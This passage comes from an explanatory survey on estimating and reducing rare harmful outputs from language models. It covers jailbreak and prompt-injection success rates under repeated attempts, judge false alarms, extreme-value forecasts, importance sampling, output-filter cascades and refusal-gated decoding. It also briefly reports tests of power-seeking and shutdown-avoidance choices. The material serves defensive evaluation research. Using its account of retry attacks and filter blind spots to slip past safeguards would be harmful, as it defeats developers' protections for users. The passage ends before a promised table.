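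SABER can also forecast how many tries a given success rate requires. In three cases, it forecast that reaching 95% would take 466, 382 and 197 tries per request. The actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

Under Feng and colleagues' formula, risk grows slowly with N when a is small, although they remark that it grows rapidly. Of the requests with no success after 100 tries, 40% still have none after 1,000 if a is 0.4, but only 16% if a is 0.8. A small a means that many requests are very hard, so the last of them take very many tries.

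All twelve combinations had success rates above 70% at 1,000 tries, so SABER had plenty of successes to fit. If every request had a q of one in a million, 100 tries at each of 159 requests would very probably produce no successes, leaving SABER with nothing to fit. The fitted values also describe only one set of requests, and forecasting the risk from new queries is a separate problem. But the test shows that one try per request can rank attacks in the wrong order. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method had a lower success rate than another on the first try but a higher one by the fifteenth.

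### Results from commercial models

A prompt injection attack hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page, and succeeds if the model follows them. Anthropic publishes the success rates of these attacks for several numbers of attempts. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

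In the system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic also reports a test in which the model operated a computer and the attacker could refine the attack over 200 attempts. VentureBeat gives similar figures for Opus 4.6, from the system card of February 2026. For the newer Opus 5, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results within 15 attempts. The last column below is what the one-attempt rate would lead to if every test case were equally risky and every attempt independent:

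| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts | If all cases were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% at 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.5, computer use, no added safeguards, standard thinking | 0.71% | 28.6% at 200 | 76% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards, extended thinking | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | ~100% |
| Opus 4.8, indirect prompt injection | 0.5% | 5.5% at 15 | 7% |
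| Opus 5, indirect prompt injection | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 | 3% |

The measured rates are lower than the last column in every row, even though the attacker in the computer-use test could learn from earlier failures. The gap is large at 100 or 200 attempts but small at 15, because attacks have succeeded on few cases by then and success still grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts. The tests differ too much to judge from the rows how much safer one model is than another. Within the last test, though, attackers succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 20% of the time within 15 attempts, ten times the rate for Opus 5.

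The non-zero 200-attempt figures for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and the older Sonnet 4.5 are all multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests they come from only 14 test scenarios. Such a small sample would explain why Sonnet 4.5 did worse at 200 attempts with added safeguards (92.9%) than without them (85.7%), since the difference would be a single scenario.

No attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking in that test, even after 200 attempts. Anthropic plans to build stronger attacks because the model had reached the limit of what the test could measure. If there were 14 scenarios, having no successes is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with attacks succeeding in up to 19% of similar scenarios.

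### Repeated attempts also find the judge's mistakes

A judge's false positives add up over repeated tries just as harmful replies do. A judge that mislabels 0.7% of harmless replies as harmful would report at least one success on about half of all requests after 100 tries each, even if the model never produced anything harmful.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the judge matters. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, an open model from 2023, without changing the wording, and drew 100 replies to each at a temperature of 0.8. They then counted the requests with at least one success:

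| How the study decided that a reply was a success | One reply per request | 100 replies per request |
|---|---|---|
| It contains none of a list of refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
| A trained classifier rates it as risky | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B finds it specific and convincing, and not a refusal | 0% | 50% |
| Informal reading by a person | not reported | about 42% |

The 100% score means only that every request had at least one reply without a listed refusal phrase. Some of those replies were incoherent text that repeated words from the request. The stricter 50% score is more believable, because a person who read the replies Qwen3 had flagged mostly agreed with its judgments. But that person used no fixed criteria, and nobody has independently validated Qwen3 for this task.

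Even the stricter result is a large increase from zero. At least 25 of the 5,000 replies (0.5%) must have passed Qwen3's test. A model that complies at that rate would have about a 78% chance of giving no harmful replies in a single pass through 50 requests, so the zero in the first column is consistent with the second column. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training may make harmful replies less likely without removing them. The study tested one small model on 50 requests, so it can't show how newer commercial models would behave.

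They also tested one attack method on Vicuna, another small open model, drawing five replies per request instead of one. The attack's success rate, as scored by Qwen3, rose from 32% to 66%. If every request had the same 32% chance of success per reply, the rate would have risen to 85%.

In a May 2026 study from the chip company Qualcomm, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit make the opposite complaint, that many reported successes don't last. They counted an attack as successful only if the judge returned a harmful verdict ten times in a row. Compared with a single verdict, this lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. One method's success rate fell from 96% to 80%.

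When they set the judge's temperature to zero, the drop disappeared. They conclude that the judge's randomness caused all of it, so the unstable successes were mostly borderline replies on which the judge kept changing its verdict. The paper describes this problem inconsistently. Its introduction says that raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 inflates single-verdict success by up to 54 points, but the results section reports a fall of up to 54 points, from 86% to 32% in one case with ten verdicts required. A fall makes sense there because a random judge is less likely to give the same verdict ten times. The paper also describes its test set as 10 prompts in one place and 1,000 in another.

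If a prompt works half the time, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 99.9%, and the chance that all ten succeed is 0.1%. The chance that every try succeeds matters to someone who wants to share a prompt that works reliably for others. Someone who wants one harmful reply for themselves can keep retrying an unreliable prompt, as long as the reply they end up with is actually harmful and not a harmless one the judge mislabeled.

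That person also has to recognise the right reply. Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of a set of mathematics problems in 100 tries, and to 98.4% in 10,000. When they used majority voting or a reward model to choose the final answer, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Someone who collected thousands of conflicting answers to a dangerous technical question might likewise have a correct one without knowing which it was. This difficulty offers little protection when success is easy to check, as with malicious code that can be tested by running it.

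## Can rare harmful outputs be measured or forecast before release?

Under the 3/m rule, ruling out a harm rate of one in a billion takes three billion clean replies, which is more than anyone can judge before a release. Researchers have tried two approaches that need fewer replies. One extrapolates from the most dangerous queries in a small test. The other samples from an altered model that produces the rare output often, then corrects the estimate for the alteration.

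Rare harmful outputs can be measured and forecast before release, within limits. Most forecasts for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test came within a factor of ten of the true value. Researchers have estimated individual probabilities as low as one in a billion for outputs that a program can check exactly, such as a particular word. For whole harmful answers, researchers have checked such estimates only down to about one in 10,000.

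### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues ask what will happen when a model answers n queries, given a test on a much smaller number m of the same kind. They forecast three quantities:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries. It stands for the most effective jailbreak in the batch.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
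- The aggregate risk, as before, is the chance of at least one harmful output across all n queries.

A test that draws one reply per query and finds no harm doesn't show which queries were most likely to produce it. Jones and colleagues therefore measure the elicitation probability of every test query, which differs between queries even when all of them look safe.

### A straight line through the ten worst queries

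The method gives each query a score that depends on its elicitation probability q:

score = −ln(−ln q)

The score rises with q, from −2.63 for a query with q = 10^-6 to −2.22 for one with q = 10^-4, and grows without limit as q approaches 1.

Let S be the share of queries that score above a given value. Jones and colleagues assume that for high scores, ln S falls in a straight line:

ln S = a × score + b, with a negative.

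They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast for n queries, they need Q, the score that one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives −ln n = aQ + b, so

Q = −(ln n + b)/a.

(Jones and colleagues print this formula with −b instead of +b, apparently a misprint, since the preceding line of their derivation leads to +b.) Inverting the score gives the elicitation probability q, since −ln q = e^(−Q). Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −ln q by the same factor.

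Suppose a test of 1,000 queries shows that the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^-6 and the top 0.1% have at least 10^-4. Between these two points, −ln q shrinks from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. The forecast continues at that pace:

| Share of queries at or above this level | −ln q | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | test |
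| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 in a million | 2.7 | 6.5% | forecast |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.8 | 16% | forecast |

In this example, a is −5.68 and b is −19.5. The misprinted sign would give 99.7% for the one-in-a-million query instead of 6.5%.

If the line held up to 2.5 billion messages a day, about one message a day would have an elicitation probability above 50%. Averaging the elicitation probability over the whole curve gives a harm rate of about 1.3 × 10^-6, or 3,300 harmful outputs a day. More than four-fifths of those outputs would come from the top 0.1% of queries, and a test of 1,000 queries would include only about one such query.

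The case for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value follows one of three distribution types as the number of draws grows. One type, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail in which ln S is a straight line. Jones and colleagues give an intuitive reason to expect that type here, based on how regularly log loss falls as training grows, but they don't prove that it applies.

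The line always forecasts that, if n is large enough, some query will get a harmful reply almost every time. If no query could push a model's elicitation probability above, say, 20%, the forecast would eventually be too high.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out a particular fact, and the researchers removed those that already contained the answer. They then measured how likely two Claude models and the corresponding base models were to produce a target sentence. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the queries and compared these forecasts with the results for up to 90,000 others.

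They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores, called the log-normal method. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten:

| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, target sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, keyword | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, target sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |

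The bell curve does worse because its shape depends mostly on ordinary queries, which reveal little about the extreme ones. In the keyword test, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of the one informative word in the target sentence, given the words before it. They made forecasts only when no query in the small test had crossed the threshold, which is when a developer would need a forecast.

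The straight-line forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.4 powers of ten, a factor of about 2,500. The average error fell from about 2.0 powers of ten with 100 test queries to about 1.3 with 1,000.

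Underestimating risk is the more dangerous error because it falsely reassures developers. The straight-line forecast underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. A perfect forecast would be too low 63% of the time, rather than the 50% that Jones and colleagues give for an unbiased method. This is because they forecast the level that one query in n exceeds, and a batch of n queries has a 63% chance of containing at least one such query. The straight-line method's 34% therefore looks more cautious than they suggest.

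Jones and colleagues also tried the method on unwanted choices by a model acting as an assistant. They wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model what role to play, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. They acknowledge that a choice between two written options may not predict what the model would do in a real task.

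The forecasts were less useful for deciding how to search for failures. In 223 comparisons between many queries from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one, the forecasts were right about which option was better 63% of the time. Always choosing the option that was more often better would have been right 54% of the time. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

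### From thousands of queries to billions

In these tests, the deployment was at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation. A day of ChatGPT traffic is more than a million times larger than a 1,000-query evaluation. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at such volumes, since it only requires extending the same line further along the graph, but checking this would require measuring billions of queries.

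Extending the line further also magnifies errors in its starting points. In the worked example, if the top 0.1% of queries began at 3 × 10^-5 instead of 10^-4, the forecast for the one-in-a-million query would fall from 6.5% to 1.2%. If they began at 3 × 10^-4, it would rise to 19%. Errors of this size are easy to make when the line is fitted to only ten queries, and the method doesn't give a margin of error for its forecasts.

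The tests also assume that future queries resemble the test queries. Unlike SABER, which forecasts the effect of retrying the same queries, this method forecasts the effect of sending new ones, but only of the same kind. Someone who studies a model's refusals and adjusts the wording is no longer drawing from the same set. Developers could reduce the problem by updating the forecast from live traffic, which Jones and colleagues suggest as a form of monitoring.

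A more basic difficulty for well-protected models is that the probability of any correct answer, unlike that of a target sentence, has to be estimated by sampling. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues drew 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries, or 500 when too few queries had produced a correct answer. Their forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, but they had left out topics where a hundred queries already included one that worked at least half the time, and kept those where correct answers were still common enough to count. If the ten worst queries in a test had elicitation probabilities of one in a million, 500 replies to each would almost certainly contain no correct answers, leaving no scores to fit a line to.

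### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling makes such small probabilities measurable. Instead of waiting for the real model to produce a harmful reply, the evaluator samples from a proposal model, an altered version that produces harmful replies often. Each harmful reply then gets a weight:

weight = probability of the reply under the real model / its probability under the proposal model

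The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of replies drawn, harmless ones included.

Suppose harmful replies have a probability of one in a million under the real model and one in ten under the proposal model, and each is 100,000 times more likely under the proposal. A sample of 1,000 replies from the proposal model contains about 100 harmful ones, each with a weight of 10^-5. Their weights add up to 0.001, and dividing by the 1,000 replies gives an estimate of one in a million. Sampling directly from the real model would take about a million replies to produce one harmful reply.

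Angell and colleagues used this method to estimate the elicitation probabilities of whole replies. They built their proposal models by activation steering. They averaged a model's internal activations over unsafe examples and over safe ones, then added a multiple of the difference to the activations as the model generated text. To keep the weights from varying too much, they mixed in the original model's probabilities or switched back to the original model after the first few tokens.

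Most estimates from 1,000 steered replies to the StrongREJECT requests agreed with the results of 10,000 ordinary replies. Across their tests, Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and that 500 are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would have about a 5% chance of including even one harmful reply. They also report that applying extreme value theory to these estimates accurately predicts average and worst-case harm on queries outside the test.

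The comparison with 10,000 ordinary replies can't confirm probabilities much below one in 10,000, because the smallest non-zero result is one hit. Much smaller estimates, such as the 5 × 10^-12 for one Phi-4 request, rest on the weights alone. The method also needs access to a model's internals, so outside testers can't apply it to a closed commercial model without the developer's help.

An importance-sampling estimate can be badly wrong with no sign of error. Suppose a model can reach a harmful answer by two routes, with probabilities of 10^-7 and 9 × 10^-7, and the proposal model makes the first route a million times as likely but leaves the second unchanged. Nearly every sample of 1,000 replies will contain about 100 harmful ones, all from the first route, and give an estimate of about 10^-7, a tenth of the true probability. About one sample in 1,100 will include a reply from the second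 route, whose weight of 1 pushes the estimate above one in a thousand. These rare, very high estimates bring the average up to the true probability.

### Events as rare as one in a billion

To test an estimator on very rare events, researchers need to know the events' true probabilities, so they have chosen events that are easy to check. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied tiny models with one, two and four layers. They fed in random strings of tokens, such as fragments of Python code or Spanish words, and asked how often the model would give a particular next token the highest probability. Decoding was greedy, so only the input was random.

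The reference probabilities came from running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, and the tokens chosen for the test had probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimator had about 65,000 runs, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once. At 10^-9, the reference probability is based on only about four occurrences, so it could easily be wrong by half.

Wu and Hilton compared two approaches:

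- Their importance-sampling methods search for inputs that make the target token likely, using the model's gradients, which show how a small change to each input token would affect the target's logit.
- Activation extrapolation doesn't search for such inputs. The better of its two versions records the model's internal state just before the output for n ordinary inputs, splits each state into two parts, and pairs every first part with every second. This turns 65,000 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of them in which the target token wins.

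Importance sampling performed best, and the better form of extrapolation also beat plain sampling. But Wu and Hilton still see a use for extrapolation, because searching for inputs that produce a rare output can be infeasible. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a given code is infeasible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. A search could also fail for a model that misbehaved only on some well-hidden trigger.

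*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested the same methods on the same benchmark and found that their ranking depends on how errors are scored. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned zero. Wu and Hilton's error measure is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they had first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Extrapolation never returned zero but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest events, because it treats the two parts of the internal state as independent when they are only uncorrelated.

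Parulekar and Liu added a method that reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with a population of internal states, keeps those closest to producing the target token, copies and slightly alters them, and repeats. If each of six stages keeps a tenth of the population, the estimate is 0.1^6, or one in a million. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, this method matched or beat extrapolation. Extrapolation did better under Wu and Hilton's measure, which gives a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and only 1.4 for one ten times too high. A developer who worries more about missing a danger than about a false alarm might therefore reasonably prefer extrapolation, which tends to overestimate.

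These two studies estimate how often random inputs lead to a fixed response. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the input and estimates how often random sampling produces a rare text, which is closer to an elicitation probability. Its proposal model is a copy of the original, trained to make the event more likely. A penalty for moving away from the original limits how far the copy concentrates on a few easy routes to the event, and the penalty's strength adjusts automatically to how uneven the importance weights are.

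The method was tested on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma-2, using 319 events. In most of them, a chosen word had to appear in the 10 to 50 tokens after "Once upon a time". Others required three words, or text that a simple classifier rated as profane.

For GPT-2 texts of 50 tokens and words with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7, the method needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time. Plain sampling needed about 92 million. Training each proposal model took another 38,400 texts, but even counting those, the method was more than 800 times as efficient. For common events, the training isn't worth it. Plain sampling was roughly 60 times as efficient for estimating the probability of three ordinary words appearing in order, which was about one in 400.

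The method also reduced sampling less when events were more complicated. It cut the number of samples by a factor of up to 2,090 when three words had to appear in a set order, but by a factor of at most 196 when they could appear in any order, because the proposal model then had to cover every ordering.

### From one word to a harmful answer

The probability of a harmful answer is harder to estimate than the probability of these events. Wu and Hilton call their setting unrealistic because an operator who feared one token could block it. They worry about outputs that involve long stretches of text or a series of actions. A harmful answer can also be worded in a huge number of ways, and a proposal model has to cover the likely ones to avoid the two-route problem.

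Weights are less stable for longer replies because a reply's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If every ratio were off by 5% in the same direction, the weight would be off by a factor of about 11 for a 50-token reply and about 40 billion for a 500-token reply. Angell and colleagues avoid most of this instability by returning to the original model after a few tokens, which makes every later ratio exactly 1. But this helps only when the first few tokens determine whether the reply is harmful.

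Training a proposal model also requires a signal that shows when it is getting closer to the event. For a single word, the signal is the word's probability at each step. A harmful answer has no such measure, so Yang and colleagues suggest using a step that the event requires. If the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and deleting data, training could raise the probability of the delete command, and the estimate would still count only the cases in which the whole event happened. Their early experiments suggest that this can work, but that errors grow as the signal tracks the event less closely.

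Checking the result may be the hardest part. For a single word, Yang and colleagues could add up the model's probabilities for that word along each text, so even texts without the word contributed to the reference value. This method doesn't work when a judge has to read the finished reply. Measuring a probability of 10^-9 to within about 10% by plain sampling takes around 10^11 replies, or 40 days of traffic at 2.5 billion messages a day.

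Wu and Hilton point out that formally defined events can cover more than the term suggests. For example, one could define "the model writes buggy code" as "GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether this code has bugs". This definition is precise, but the resulting estimate measures how often GPT-4 reports bugs, including when it is wrong.

### When most alarms are false

Judges' mistakes matter far more at low harm rates than at high ones. Suppose a judge catches every harmful reply and wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand. If the true harm rate is one in a million, a million replies contain one harmful reply and produce about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in a thousand is right. At 2.5 billion messages a day:

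| True harm rate | Harmful outputs flagged per day | False alarms per day | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 25 million | 2.5 million | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 250,000 | 2.5 million | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 2,500 | 2.5 million | 0.1% |
| 1 in a billion | 2.5 | 2.5 million | 0.0001% |

A judge that performs extremely well on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies can therefore be nearly useless for measuring a rare harm. Missed cases distort the estimate much less than false alarms do. Missing half the harmful replies halves the measured rate, while the false alarms in this example make it a thousand times too large.

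Subtracting the expected number of false alarms requires a very precise estimate of the judge's false-alarm rate. If the harm rate is one in a million and the false-alarm rate is one in a thousand, an evaluator would need to run the judge on about 4 billion replies already known to be harmless to estimate the false-alarm rate with a standard error of half the harm rate.

Checking flags a second time works better. If a second judge has the same false-alarm rate but makes independent mistakes, half of the flags they agree on are correct. If both judges tend to make the same mistakes, the second adds little. People can check the roughly 1,000 flags from a test of a million replies, but not 2.5 million flags a day.

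Importance sampling doesn't correct for the judge's false alarms. It estimates how often the judge would flag the real model's replies, which in this example is about one in a thousand, however small the true harm rate is. A single false alarm can badly distort the estimate, because an ordinary refusal is typically less likely under the unsafe proposal model than under the real one and so has a weight above 1. If the judge mistakenly flags one refusal among 1,000 samples, that reply adds more than 0.001 to the estimate, which is over a thousand times the probability the evaluator is trying to measure.

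False alarms can also make a forecast too low. In the earlier example, the top 1% of queries started at 10^-6 and the top 0.1% at 10^-4. With this judge, both levels would appear to be about one in a thousand, because false alarms would far outnumber real harmful outputs at both. The typical query would also look far more dangerous than it is. The line through the scores would therefore be almost flat, and the forecast for the one-in-a-million query would be 0.14% instead of 6.5%, or about 45 times too low.

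## What lowers the number of harmful outputs, and by how much?

The number of harmful outputs that reach users is a product of three factors:

harmful outputs reaching users = number of samples × harm rate per sample × share that gets past the filters

A safety measure has to lower at least one of these to help. The examples below mostly start from 2.5 billion messages a day and an average harm rate of one in a million, which gives 2,500 harmful outputs a day with no filter.

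### Output filters

An output filter is a classifier that reads each reply, often while the model is still writing it, and blocks replies that look harmful. If it misses one harmful reply in a thousand, it cuts 2,500 harmful replies a day to 2.5. A second filter with the same miss rate would cut that to 0.0025 a day, or about one every 13 months, if its mistakes were independent of the first filter's.

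Real filters often miss the same harmful replies. Suppose a tenth of harmful replies get past every filter, perhaps because they are in a language missing from all the filters' training data. One filter then leaves about 252 harmful outputs a day, and ten filters still leave 250. A developer whose test set also lacked that language would measure a miss rate of one in a thousand for one filter and expect it to leave only 2.5 harmful outputs a day.

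The number of harmful outputs also depends on how the operator connects the filters. If either filter can block a reply, a harmful reply gets through only when both miss it, so their miss rates multiply. In a cascade, a cheap filter checks every reply and sends only the suspicious ones to a better filter, which decides whether to block them. A harmful reply then gets through if either filter misses it. Two filters that each miss one in a thousand harmful replies would leave 5 harmful outputs a day in a cascade. Operators accept this because a cascade costs less and refuses fewer harmless requests, and they can reduce the misses by setting the first filter to flag replies more readily.

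Multiplying the harm rate by an average miss rate can also underestimate how many harmful outputs remain. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) used classifiers to discard completions that described an injury, and estimated that 2.2 in 100,000 of the accepted completions still did. That estimate is too low if the classifiers miss a larger share of injuries on the prompts most likely to produce them. It also rests on very few observed misses, so a few undetected ones could raise it substantially.

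### Anthropic's published results

Anthropic's filters target help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks about twentyfold, from 86% to 4.4%. It also refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries, which would be 9.5 million a day at 2.5 billion daily messages, and increased computing costs by 23.7%.

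In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared a rebuilt version of that design with three newer ones. They paid people to try to make each system answer eight questions about such weapons. An attack counted as a serious jailbreak if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Share of real queries refused | Refusals per day at 2.5 billion messages |
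|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design: separate filters for queries and replies | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% | 1.8 million |
| One filter that reads each reply together with its query | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% | 950,000 |
| Cascade of two such filters | 5 in 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% | 900,000 |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1.25 million |

The probe in the last row is a very simple classifier that reads the model's own internal activations, so it takes almost no extra compute to run. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combines the two scores. Anthropic measured the 0.05% figure on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

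The last system had the lowest jailbreak rate, but the evidence that it improves on the first design is weak. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The last system's refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the rebuilt first design's, and the two middle systems refused less often than the last one. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, which is relative to the 0.38% it originally published.

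These tests don't give a miss rate for harmful replies that a model produces by chance, since the attackers were trying to get past the filters. They do provide some evidence on whether different filters miss the same attacks. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the scores of two ordinary classifiers resembled each other more than the probe's scores resembled those of the larger classifier. Adding the probe to the larger classifier stopped more attacks than adding the smaller classifier did. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used to test it, which inflates the results, though equal weights did almost as well for the best pair. Two different kinds of filter probably work better together than two of the same kind, but the probe and the classifier were trained on much the same data, so both could miss harmful outputs of a kind that the data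 doesn't cover.

### Who can change the decoding settings

A provider can fix the decoding settings so that users can't raise the harm rate by changing them. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many companies' models, OpenAI rejects requests to GPT-6 Astra that set a temperature. The earlier GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is "none", according to a table that users compiled in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists efforts from "low" to "max" for the newer model, but not "none".

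How much such a limit helps depends on how many people would otherwise use extreme settings. Suppose callers responsible for 1% of traffic set the temperature to 1.5, and each harmful reply depends on a single one-in-a-million token. At that temperature the token becomes about 100 times as likely, so those callers receive 2,500 harmful outputs a day, while everyone else together receives 2,475. Fixing the temperature at the default of 1 would halve the total, leaving about 2,500 a day.

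Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can choose any decoding settings. The defaults sometimes protect against harmful outputs by accident, because the text they produce becomes incoherent at high temperatures. Howard and colleagues found that 99.97% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies at T = 2 were degenerate with its default top-p of 0.9. When they switched to another truncation rule, the text became coherent again.

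### Refusal-Gated Decoding

Howard and colleagues wanted the variety of high-temperature text without the weaker refusals that come with it. Their method, Refusal-Gated Decoding, first checks what the model would say under greedy decoding:

1. The model starts a greedy reply, and the software compares it with a list of refusal openings after each token. The list combines common phrases with others learned from that model's own refusals.
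2. If the text stops matching any opening, usually within three tokens, the software throws it away and samples a normal high-temperature reply from scratch.
3. If the text keeps matching, the model finishes the greedy reply and the user gets that refusal.

The experiment used seven open models and 2,650 prompts from three public benchmarks, about half of which a model should refuse. Ten replies were sampled per prompt at each temperature, and a majority vote of three judge models decided which replies were refusals. At T = 2, ordinary sampling preserved 91.9% of the refusals that the models gave under greedy decoding. The gate raised this to 98.3%, cutting the share of refusals lost from 8.1% to 1.7%.

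The gate matters more for repeated attempts, because it returns the same refusal every time it recognises one. The table shows the share of greedily refused prompts for which at least one of ten replies was a coherent non-refusal:

| Model | T = 1, ordinary sampling | T = 1, with the gate | T = 2, ordinary sampling | T = 2, with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 9.6% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
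| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 4.3% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 6.1% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 4.0% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 4.8% | 38.2% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 1.3% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 1.5% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

At T = 2, the gate cut this share by a factor of 2 to 10. Most of the remaining failures came from refusals the software didn't recognise, often because the model deflected or pushed back in words that weren't on the list. The software missed 20.3% of Qwen2.5's refusals under greedy decoding and 2.5% of Llama's.

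When the gate recognises a refusal, the chance of a harmful reply drops to practically zero, however many times someone asks. This makes the method more promising for very rare harm than it looks from the percentages. In the invented service described earlier, with three kinds of dangerous query, a gate that recognised every refusal would cut harmful outputs from 11,500 a day to 1,500. Greedy decoding alone would cut them to 2,500.

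The gate added only 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time for queries the model didn't refuse, whereas writing out a full greedy reply first nearly doubled it. A variant that predicts the refusal from the model's internal activations added at most 0.5%, although for six of the seven models that figure excludes the time needed to read the activations. At least 98.1% of the prompts that the models answered under greedy decoding still went to ordinary sampling. Screening prompts with a separate classifier preserved about as many refusals, but one such classifier diverted up to 77% of the prompts that a model would have answered.

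The gate gives no protection on prompts that the model answers under greedy decoding. When the greedy answer was harmless, the judges still rated between 0.7% and 1.4% of the sampled replies at T = 2 as harmful. Howard and colleagues consider this a low risk, but the rate, measured on benchmark prompts, is about ten thousand times the one-in-a-million rate used here. The judges may also have been slightly lenient. When three of the researchers labelled 50 replies by hand, the judges disagreed with the human majority on five, counting all five as refusals when most of the researchers did not.

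### Borrowing caution from a smaller model

In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) lowered the harm rate per sample by training a 1.1-billion-parameter model to return to refusing even after a harmful start, and having it draft tokens for a larger model to check. While the two models mostly agree, the next token normally comes from those that both rank highly. When they often disagree, which suggests a jailbreak, the software can also choose tokens that only the small model ranks highly, and it gives that model's rankings more weight.

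Wang and colleagues tested this against attackers who write the start of a compliant reply. When attackers wrote the first 20 tokens, the method cut their success rate from 34.2% to 5.8% on Llama 2 7B and from 68.8% to 10.3% on Vicuna. Llama 2 wrongly refused 20.8% of a set of harmless but sensitive prompts, up from 20.0%, while an earlier method called SafeDecoding raised this to 28.4%. Drafting also cut the time per token by 8% to 29%. The main loss was in mathematics, where the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 dropped from 32.3% to 26.5% on a standard test. All of these runs used greedy decoding on models with at most 13 billion parameters, so they don't show how the method affects rare outputs under sampling.

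### Retry limits and repairs

An operator can also limit how often one person may retry a dangerous request, or repair the queries that have already produced harm, for instance by blocking them. Both measures depend heavily on how the risk is spread. The three services below all start with 2,500 harmful outputs a day:

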